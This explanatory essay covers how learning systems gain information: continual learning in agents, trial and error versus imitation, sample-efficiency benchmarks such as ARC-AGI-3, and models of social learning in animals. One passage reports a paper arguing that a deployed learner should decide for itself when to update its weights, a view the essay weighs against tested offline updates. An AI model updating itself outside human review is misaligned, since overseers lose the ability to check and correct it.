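*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model becomes steadily more likely to answer from its weights rather than the prompt as the prompt gets longer. A developer who adds more documents to correct an outdated fact may therefore make the correction less effective.

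Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a way to decide whether new data belong in the prompt or in the weights. They measure both by how many bits they save the model when it predicts new outcomes. On average,

saving = information stored + correction of the model's prior − information the model fails to use.

Extra context can make predictions worse if the last term grows faster than the first. One test used a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Eight sets of points that missed the relevant feature nearly doubled the number of bits needed to describe it, while one set that included the feature cut that number about a hundredfold.

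Whether training or in-context learning works better also depends on the amount of data. In every run, a model trained on 128 designs predicted air pressure on a wing better than one that learned from the same designs in context. With 32 designs, in-context learning won in two runs out of three. Developers can also combine the two approaches. The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) converts a passage into a small set of additional weights, so the model can answer questions about the passage without having it in the prompt.

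### Whether models in use keep what they learn

An agent built on a language model can keep learning with fixed weights if it stores its experience elsewhere. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes one that used the feedback a deployed system already receives. Corrections helped it solve 22 tasks it had never solved without them. When it instead saved its own successful solutions, it retained 88% of them. The saved material also helped a different model, so it was not useful only to the model that produced it. But the tasks were largely independent, so the results are better evidence that agents can remember solutions than that they can apply them to new problems.

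Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested that second ability in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, while the other started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

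Memory mostly saved time, as a good prior does for an agent that will soon gather plenty of evidence anyway. Relevant notes from earlier problems changed how the agents started and searched, but did not consistently improve their final solutions. Part of the early lead came from the scoring, since an agent scored zero until it submitted a valid solution, and every agent did so sooner with memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark in which later assignments build on earlier ones, also describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agents.

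Storing new facts in the weights is harder. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the language model Qwen3 invented facts one at a time, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They used either the bare statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After 20 facts, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones if all the training used bare statements, and 46% if it all used varied examples. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although under more lenient grading.

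The researchers then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the two kinds of training separately. These are the shares of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts: bare statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

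Forgetting depended on how the model learned the later facts. How it learned the first fact made no clear difference, so a developer can't protect a fact just by teaching it well. The forgotten facts had not disappeared entirely. When a model trained on bare statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating that fact. The invented facts were also a hard test, because most of them contradicted what the model already knew.

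The benefit of varied examples fits an earlier result in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports that simply continuing to train a language model on a small collection of documents is ineffective, and proposes first generating a larger synthetic collection from them. Replaying experience can also help. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores an agent's experience and repeatedly trains the agent's weights on it while the agent stays in use. On one adversarial task, the agent transferred what it learned to later scenarios better, and forgot less, than with in-context learning. Weight updates can therefore work better than learning from the prompt, but one task is little evidence of how often they will.

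Developers also have to decide who controls the updates. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends collecting experience during use, updating the weights offline, and deploying the new version only after it passes tests on both old and new tasks. *Position* (2026) argues that a reinforcement learner that still receives feedback after deployment should decide for itself when and how to update. Such an agent could adapt sooner, but O'Neill and colleagues' results favour the more cautious procedure for now. They show that a model can learn each new fact and still become unable to use most of the earlier ones.

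## How fast one agent learns by trial and error and by imitation

Some ways of learning give an agent far more information per observation than others, whether the agent stores what it learns in its weights or only works it out from its prompt. Suppose an agent has to open a lock by picking the one right option out of four at each of ten steps. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Identifying the right option at each step takes two bits of information, so identifying the whole sequence takes 20 bits.

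If the agent finds out only after the tenth step whether it has opened the lock, and it never repeats a sequence, it has to try about half of the possible sequences on average, or roughly 524,000. If the lock instead clicks after every right choice, the agent can solve one step at a time. It then makes between zero and three errors per step, with an average of 1.5, or about 15 for the whole lock. If the agent watches someone open the lock, it gets all 20 bits from that one demonstration.

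Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. It depends partly on how much information each observation carries. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This is never more than one bit, which it reaches when success and failure are equally likely. The first choice on the clicking lock has a 25% chance of being right, so its result carries 0.81 bits. The first attempt on the silent lock carries about 0.00002 bits, because the agent was almost certain to fail and the failure excludes only one sequence in a million. A success would reveal all 20 bits at once, but it is too rare to raise the average much.

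### Learning from a reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, an agent often gets no reward until it has completed a whole series of correct actions. In the video game Freeway, for example, a player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which describes a game-playing agent, an agent acting at random would almost surely not score within 100,000 frames.

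When developers train a language model to solve maths problems this way, the model writes an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and a program checks only the final result. In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and the program subtracts the group's average from each reward. If eight of 32 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so right answers end up with 0.75 and wrong ones with −0.25. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely, including any false steps, and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

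*LoRA Without Regret*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning with a final reward and from supervised learning, in which it predicts text that someone has already written. Supervised learning "arguably" provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in an episode, while a final reward provides a roughly constant amount however long the episode is. With thousands of tokens per episode, a model would absorb about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning. In one of the company's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which would supply about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. At the same rate, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, would supply 5.3 million bits.

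These figures are upper limits for pass-or-fail rewards, because the company assumed one bit per answer rather than measuring it. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts gets only 0.47 bits from each attempt. The supervised side of the comparison is also rough, because much of any text is easy to predict and some of the rest, such as a stranger's phone number, is useless.

Thinking Machines measured how many adjustable numbers a model needs to store what it learns. It used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on maths, training about 3 million additional weights worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own. On large supervised datasets, small sets of additional weights did worse than full training once they ran out of capacity. We would expect this if a final reward supplies little information,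 although a task can also need few changes for other reasons.

Computation widens the gap. *bits per sample*, a commentary on Dwarkesh Patel's website, expresses learning efficiency as

bits per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × bits per sample.

For most of training, reinforcement learning does worse on both terms, because the model has to generate tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward, and that reward provides little information.

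### Imitation as prediction

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a learner that receives records of the situations a demonstrator met and the action the demonstrator took in each. The learner trains to predict the action from the situation, as an image classifier learns to predict the label of a photograph. It never sees a reward and doesn't have to stumble on a success, which is why imitation usually needs less experience than reinforcement learning. A language model's pre-training has the same form, with the text so far as the situation and the next token that a human wrote as the action.

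An imitator's actions affect what it encounters next, whereas a network's guess about one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to get back from the edge of the road. A small steering error moves the car slightly to one side, where the program has seen fewer examples and makes a larger error.

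Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the demonstrator would meet, and let the task last T steps. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t also ruins every step after it. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

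ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length. For a learner that makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, the difference between recovering and not recovering is large:

| Length of task | Wrong steps if the learner recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

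Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes and gradually handing control from the demonstrator to the learner, so that the training data included situations the learner's own actions led to. They tried this on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator. In a later method called DAgger, the learner acts while the demonstrator states what it would have done at each step. DAgger limits the loss to linear growth if one wrong action does only limited damage once the demonstrator takes over again, but it requires a demonstrator who is available to answer at every step.

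### What later theory changed

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues found that this often makes plain imitation look worse than it is, because longer demonstrations also give the learner more data. They analysed training with the log loss, which is the usual choice for language models and penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action.

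The length of a run can matter less than expected, as a simple case shows. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has to choose among 1,000 candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), one of which is the demonstrator's. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of matching any one entire demonstration. Its chance of matching 1,400 of them is 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. Even if all 999 other candidates were this close to the demonstrator, the chance that any of them matches all 1,400 would be below one in 1,000.

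A learner that departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of runs loses at most 1% of the largest possible reward, however long the runs are. If every step can earn one point, the maximum loss therefore grows in proportion to the task's length, not its square. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses one policy throughout. If it needs a separate policy for every step, each policy gets only one example per demonstration, and the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also return if the demonstrator chooses its actions partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's loss relative to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task, once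 the researchers had put rewards on a common scale. Results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut.

An imitator can copy a word or a button press exactly, but it can only approximate a continuous action such as the angle of a robot's joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of such a task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their construction, the demonstrations don't reveal which of two physical systems the learner is controlling, and corrections that steady one system can destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a case, applying no control caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but smaller errors by the end.

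The proof applies only to imitators that respond smoothly to the current situation and have at most a fixed amount of randomness, so roboticists can avoid its limits by using more complicated ones. One common technique is to have the robot carry out a short sequence of actions before it looks again, so it reacts to its own errors less often. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that this is enough when the environment is forgiving. It also recommends adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, which pushes the demonstrator off course so that the recordings include recoveries. For the steering program, this would mean nudging the careful driver's wheel now and then.

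Imitation has other limits that better theory doesn't remove. Someone must already be able to do the task and be willing to demonstrate it. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the imitator aims to match the demonstrator, who may be far from the best. An imitator can do somewhat better by learning from several demonstrators who make unrelated mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time, the action that most of them choose is right about 90% of the time. But this doesn't help with anything that all three get wrong, and an imitator receives no reward from which it could learn that a different action would have worked better.

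### Imitation followed by trial and error

Developers of language models combine imitation with trial and error. They first pre-train a model on human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that work, whether or not a human would have written them. The order matters because trial and error that would be almost hopeless from scratch can succeed quickly after imitation.

The silent lock illustrates this if the agent starts with some idea of which options are right. A language model samples each attempt afresh and may repeat itself, so with no prior knowledge it would need about a million attempts on average, twice as many as an agent that keeps a list of failures. The number falls quickly as its guesses improve:

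| Chance of the right option at each step | Chance of opening the lock in one attempt | Attempts needed on average | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 11% | 9 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 | 0.97 |

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, examines why reinforcement learning works so well for language models when its rewards carry so little information. The table suggests that much of the answer is the agent's prior. At 80% per step, the prior already supplies nearly 17 of the 20 bits, so the rewards have to supply only about three.

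*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives the theoretical version of this argument. Coverage is the probability that a pre-trained model assigns to high-quality answers, and the paper argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success, both in reinforcement learning and in drawing many answers and keeping the best. It also finds that pre-training can improve coverage faster than it reduces the model's average prediction error, which helps explain why that error is a poor guide to how well a model will do after further training.

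Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the principle by changing the starting probability directly. They rewarded language models only for producing one exact line about a box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Models learned the line quickly from the reward if supervised training had first made it more likely, but did not learn it at all if that training had made it less likely. The researchers found a similar obstacle with a competition maths problem.

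The experiment is stronger evidence for the principle than for any particular threshold. A line with a probability of 0.5% appears about once in 200 attempts, so whether a model finds it must depend on the number of attempts in the training run. The two unmodified models also differed in size.

Clay and colleagues report that a model can learn behaviour it almost never produced before if the reward gives partial credit. For the film line, they scored the model's output by how many single-character changes it needed to match the target. For the maths problem, a second model gave credit for each of five valid steps towards the solution. The researchers could design these rewards only because they already knew the line and the solution. For a problem nobody has solved, it is much harder to say which partial answers deserve credit.

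Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning with a final reward teaches models anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mainly makes successful behaviour learned in pre-training more common. The evidence is that models trained by reinforcement learning beat the original models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the original models often catch up when both get many. Suppose the original model solves a problem on 5% of attempts and the trained one on 60%. After 100 attempts, the original has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, so the trained model's advantage has almost disappeared.

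This shows that the original model could reach the solution, but not that it could have recognised it among 99 others, as someone who needs one good answer would require. Repeated training can also extend what a model can find, because once it performs each part of a long solution reliably, it becomes likely enough to produce the whole. Models have now gone well beyond their demonstrators. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Because this was a longstanding open problem in mathematics, no human could have shown it the proof.

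### How sample-efficient agents are now

Researchers compare the sample efficiency of machines and people in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what each starts with. The Atari 100K benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps of experience, about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. Scores are scaled so that random play earns 0 and the human score is 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the human scores to professional players, and *DyMoDreamer* notes that the players had time to get used to each game under the same limits.

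*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) reports a score of 0.96, averaged over the middle half of all results, for an agent that averages the outputs of five BBF networks. A single BBF network scored 0.84, and one enlarged to about the size of all five together scored 0.72, probably because it fitted its limited experience too closely. The five networks used eight times as much computation as the single one. BBF does best when it updates its network four times as often per step of play as any of these agents did, so the five-network design could probably score higher than 0.96.

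The mean and median can lead to different conclusions. The DyMoDreamer agent's mean score across the 26 games is 156.6% of the human score, but its median is 71.3%, so it is below human level in at least half of them. A few games raise the mean a lot. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human score is 30.5, so an agent that earns 290 points counts as ten times human level. In Seaquest, the human score is above 42,000, so an agent needs far more points to reach human level.

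The main test for language is the BabyLM Challenge, now in its fourth year. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limit one standard track to 100 million words and another to 10 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that a model may train on its data up to ten times, with no limit on computation. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, but Llama 3 still trained on more than 100,000 times as much text.

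*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for models that stay within the 100-million-word limit:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 design | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Keeping track of objects through a text | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

The new models learn how to divide words into pieces as they train, instead of using a fixed division, and this gave them a small advantage. They have learned a good deal of grammar, but they do little better than guessing on the other two tests. Any ordinary 13-year-old can keep track of which object is in which box. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, though, because they have only words, while a child also sees, handles and asks about the things words refer to.

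### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark that more directly measures how well a player learns a game it hasn't seen before. The games are simple, played on a coloured grid, and come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with a human, and thinking between actions isn't counted. It therefore measures how much the player learns from each observation, including how well it chooses what to observe.

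ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, who each got one attempt at any game they played. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But players completed only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. The standard for comparison is now the median player on each level.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results from December:

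| Model | Time of result (2026) | Standard conditions | With its reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two score columns differ so much because these models learn a game without changing their weights. Under standard conditions, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it may lose the reasoning behind an earlier move and have to work it out again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when the company let it keep its reasoning and compress long histories, so part of its apparent slowness to learn was forgetting.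 With these settings, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under standard conditions.

By this measure, the best models now learn new games from fewer actions than a typical person does. But the measure is narrow. The games wait for the player to move, so a model can spend any amount of time on each move, and the runs that produced the 99.9% score cost about $19,000.

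### How much of the human advantage is prior knowledge

A person playing an Atari game for the first time already knows that balls bounce, that falling is usually bad and that a road is something to cross. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of this from the screen. A person can use this prior knowledge to try crossing the road in Freeway within seconds, so the two hours of play on the benchmark are a small part of the experience behind a human score.

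ARC-AGI-3 removes many of these familiar cues. Its games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers. They also avoid conventions such as green for "go", and were designed not to resemble existing games. Players can still draw on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the expectation that objects persist and can collide, simple geometry, an intuitive sense of gravity and momentum, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. Some of this knowledge may be innate, like newly hatched chicks' preference for objects that start moving by themselves.

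People could still learn these games, usually within 20 minutes, so their speed doesn't depend entirely on recognising ladders and keys. But more than half of their attempts at the public games failed, so people often don't learn quickly without familiar cues. The benchmark also can't measure how people would do without core knowledge, since every game relies on it.

Prior knowledge can also slow a learner down when it doesn't fit. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on the ARC Prize Foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about matching combinations of keys might be Breakout, which has a ball, a paddle and bricks, and spent its actions testing the wrong rules. It was slow to give up a mistaken prior,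 like the bird that was too confident in a feeding site, and every wasted action in these games lowers the score.

Later models made fewer errors of this kind. GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state. It is harder to tell whether this is a general ability to learn or a better prior for this type of game, because developers could train on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Claude Opus 5 with a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor.

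## When copying others pays in a changing environment

A demonstration can save an agent half a million attempts at a combination lock, but not if the combination has changed since the demonstrator learned it. Copying usually takes less effort than finding out for oneself, which biologists call individual learning, but copiers depend on others to keep checking whether what they copy is still correct.

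In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) notes that a rat that tries unfamiliar foods will sometimes eat poison, while one that eats only what its elders eat avoids most poison but misses out on new foods. Rogers modeled an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", to work out how common copying should become and whether it would make the species better off.

### Why cheap copying can leave everyone no better off

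In a simplified version of the model, the right behaviour earns 1 point and any other earns 0. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but loses c points by learning, so it scores 1 − c. A copier loses no points and adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. With probability u, the environment changes between generations and the old behaviour stops working.

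Let p be the share of copiers in the population and x the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the environment has stayed the same and the animal it copied was right. That animal was an individual learner with probability 1 − p, and so certainly right, or another copier with probability p, and so right with probability x. This gives

x = (1 − u) × (1 − p + p × x),

which rearranges to

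x = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

If the environment changes in 10% of generations and individual learning costs 0.2 points, the average payoffs are:

| Copiers in the population | Payoff of a copier | Payoff of an individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Five ninths | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three quarters | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
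| All | 0 | – | 0 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they can copy has checked the environment. Selection therefore favours copying until copiers make up five ninths of the population and score the same as individual learners. The average payoff is then back to 0.8, as it was before any animal copied. If u is greater than c, copying never spreads, because even the first copier scores 1 − u, which is less than an individual learner's 1 − c.

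The population would do best if about one third of its members were copiers. Selection pushes the share higher because individuals still do better by copying than by learning, although each new copier makes the behaviour available to other copiers a little less reliable. Lee and colleagues' passive agents, which benefited from stability they did nothing to maintain, had a similar effect.

A more stable environment doesn't raise the average payoff either. If the environment changes in only 1% of generations, copiers spread to 96% of the population, and the average payoff is still 0.8. The share of animals with the right behaviour is (1 − c)/(1 − u), so it falls from 89% to 81%, because few animals check the environment for themselves. These averages also somewhat overstate how well copiers do. A change leaves all copiers with the wrong behaviour at once, which reduces a lineage's long-term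 growth more than mistakes spread evenly over the generations.

Rogers used the model to suggest which human behaviours should fit their surroundings well. The foods worth collecting can change quickly, so foragers should rely on their own observations and choose well. Hunting techniques are hard to invent and slow to go out of date, so people should mostly copy them, and the copied techniques may fit local conditions poorly. He advised some scepticism about these predictions because the model is far too simple to describe human culture.

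### Copying, checking and learning for oneself

The result became known as Rogers's paradox because it seems to conflict with the great success of humans, who depend heavily on copying. Rogers acknowledged that culture has let humans colonise habitats far outside the range of their primate ancestors. He was disputing the argument that culture must be beneficial because natural selection produced the capacity for it. He also noted that the copiers in his model cannot favour successful individuals or useful behaviours, improve on what they copy, or decide when to copy.

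Adding even a simple check changes the result. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a solution based on a learner that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour fails. Suppose that checking costs k. In a population of such learners, everyone ends up with the right behaviour, so copying fails only when the environment has just changed. The average payoff is

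1 − k − u × c.

With the same numbers as before, and if checking doesn't lower their score, critical learners average 0.98 instead of 0.80. A pure copier in this population would score 0.90, so it could not spread unless checking lowered a critical learner's score by more than 0.08. Critical learning also works in environments that change too fast for pure copying. If the environment changed in half of all generations, critical learners would still average 0.90.

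The solution depends on animals being able to check accurately, and with little effort, whether a copied behavior works. An animal can tell within seconds whether a copied technique opens a nut, but it may never find out whether a copied diet shortens its life.

Other changes to the model have more mixed results. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, agents that combine copying with individual learning raise the population's average fitness because they can specialise. But *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* finds that in a population distributed across space, copying can become more common even while it pushes average fitness below that of individual learners.

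Fish seem to copy selectively. *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* (Kendal, Coolen and Laland) describes guppies that learned which of two coloured feeders held food and then watched other guppies eat at the opposite one. They ignored the others and went to the feeder they knew. In another version, the feeder they knew was behind an opaque barrier, so reaching it meant losing sight of the shoal and facing more danger from predators. These fish went to the feeder where they had seen the others eat. Guppies with no experience of their own also followed the others.

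Two species of stickleback differ in a similar way. Nine-spined sticklebacks can judge which of two feeding places is richer by watching how often other fish peck there, but three-spined sticklebacks choose at random after seeing the same thing. Nine-spined sticklebacks have weaker defences against predators, so they face more risk when they inspect the places themselves.

Copying can also preserve a bad habit. Researchers trained small groups of guppies to take a long route to food, then replaced the trained fish one by one with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish was removed, the newcomers still often took the long route, although a direct one was open.

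*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have tested these models in the laboratory and found that participants copy less than would maximise their earnings.

### The social learning strategies tournament

Most models compare a few strategies that their designers thought of in advance. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a simulated world, and received 104 entries. The world contained 100 possible behaviours. Most had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and each payoff could change at any time. In each round, an agent could make one of three moves:

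| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| Innovate | Learns a random new behaviour and its exact payoff |
| Observe | Copies a behaviour that another agent is using, with possible errors |
| Exploit | Uses a behaviour it knows and collects the payoff |

An agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning, and copying took as long as innovating. Agents died at random after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring, which inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under a wide range of conditions.

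Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap submitted the winning strategy, discountmachine. Both it and the runner-up learned almost entirely by copying. This surprised the organisers, because copying in this world took no less time than innovating and was more prone to error. In the paired contests, 53% of attempts to copy added no new behaviour, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

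Copying won because agents generally used the best behaviour they knew. An agent that innovates gets a random behaviour. If that is worth 1 on average, then with the kind of payoff distribution used in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth 2.3. An agent that copies someone who has tried five behaviours therefore benefits from that search without having to repeat it. When the organisers changed the simulation so that agents no longer favoured their best behaviour, copying did badly.

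Good strategies also spent little time learning and did most of it after payoffs had dropped. The top two estimated the current value of a behaviour as

w × (1 − q)ⁱ + m × (1 − (1 − q)ⁱ),

where w is the payoff they remembered, i is the number of rounds since they learned it, m is the average payoff of all behaviours and q is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in one round. Suppose an agent remembers a payoff of 5 from ten rounds ago, the average is 1 and q is 5%. The estimate is then 3.4. As the memory gets older, the estimate moves back towards what the agent would expect of a behaviour it knew nothing about.

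The organisers also tested a version of discountmachine that could only innovate, and it came last among the finalists. It established itself against the original only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round, so copying was beneficial in this environment even when change was fast.

The tournament explains why copying benefits an individual, but it doesn't fully solve Rogers's problem. The strategies that did best in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when every agent in a population used the same one. Strategies that relied only on copying needed other agents to discover new behaviours. Without such agents, these strategies depended on copying errors, which sometimes introduced a random behaviour that nobody was using. When the ten finalists competed together, however, more copying was weakly correlated with higher average payoffs (a correlation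 of 0.16).

### What "uncertainty" means in models of copying

Researchers often say that uncertainty favours copying. This is hard to test because the word can refer to how fast the environment changes, how much it differs from place to place, or how reliable an agent's information is. The effect also depends on whom the agent copies:

| What is uncertain | Effect on copying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
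| Whether the right behaviour has changed since the last generation | Less copying of elders, but possibly more copying of peers | Elders learned under the old conditions, peers under the new ones |
| Whether conditions are the same in a new place | More copying of residents after a move | A migrant's own experience may not apply there |
| Which behaviour is best, when payoffs are noisy | More or less copying | An agent's own trials mislead it, but other agents may be misled too |

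In *Some forms of uncertainty may suppress the evolution of social learning*, Turner, Moya and colleagues (2022) varied several kinds of uncertainty separately. Their agents usually chose among 100 behaviours, one of which was more likely to pay off than the rest. An agent could rely on its own experience or copy one of ten random peers, favouring those that had earned more. Each agent also inherited some of its parent's knowledge.

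Copying became more common as the best behaviour changed more often between generations, the opposite of the result in Rogers's model. A change made the parents' knowledge useless, but what peers had learned since then was still mostly useful.

Copying also depended on whether anyone had had time to find the best behaviour. If ten peers have each tried five different behaviours at random out of 100, the chance that at least one has tried the best is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If each has tried 20, the chance is 89%. In the simulations, when the best behaviour was clearly better than the others, copying rose sharply as lifetimes increased from five steps to 20. When it was only slightly better and changed often, adding options made agents copy less, because probably nobody knew which was best. Uncertainty therefore favours copying only if the copier is more uncertain than the agents it could copy.

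*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, in which some simulations divided the world into three areas with different payoffs. Agents that moved between areas tended to copy the residents, whose knowledge was more useful there than anything the migrants had learned at home.

### Knowledge that no individual could find alone

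Many animals copy, but most of what they copy is simple enough to discover alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) give the example of young rats, which come to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. The preference can spread through a colony, but any rat could have found the food by itself. In cumulative culture, individuals add to earlier discoveries until they produce something no individual could have worked out in a lifetime.

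This requires copying that loses less than each generation adds. Suppose every individual discovers g useful things in its lifetime and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge, K, stops growing when fK + g = K, so

K = g / (1 − f).

If each individual discovers one thing, knowledge levels off at two things when individuals pass on half of what they know, ten when they pass on 90%, and 100 when they pass on 99%. A small improvement in copying therefore matters most when copying is already faithful. This calculation assumes that a failed copy is simply lost. *Evolution of Learning Strategies in Changing Environments* (Bullinaria, 2018) instead models an error as turning a useful behaviour into an equally harmful one. If a fraction f of copies are correct, copying a behaviour worth 1 then yields 2f − 1 on average, so copying does more harm than good when f is below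 50%.

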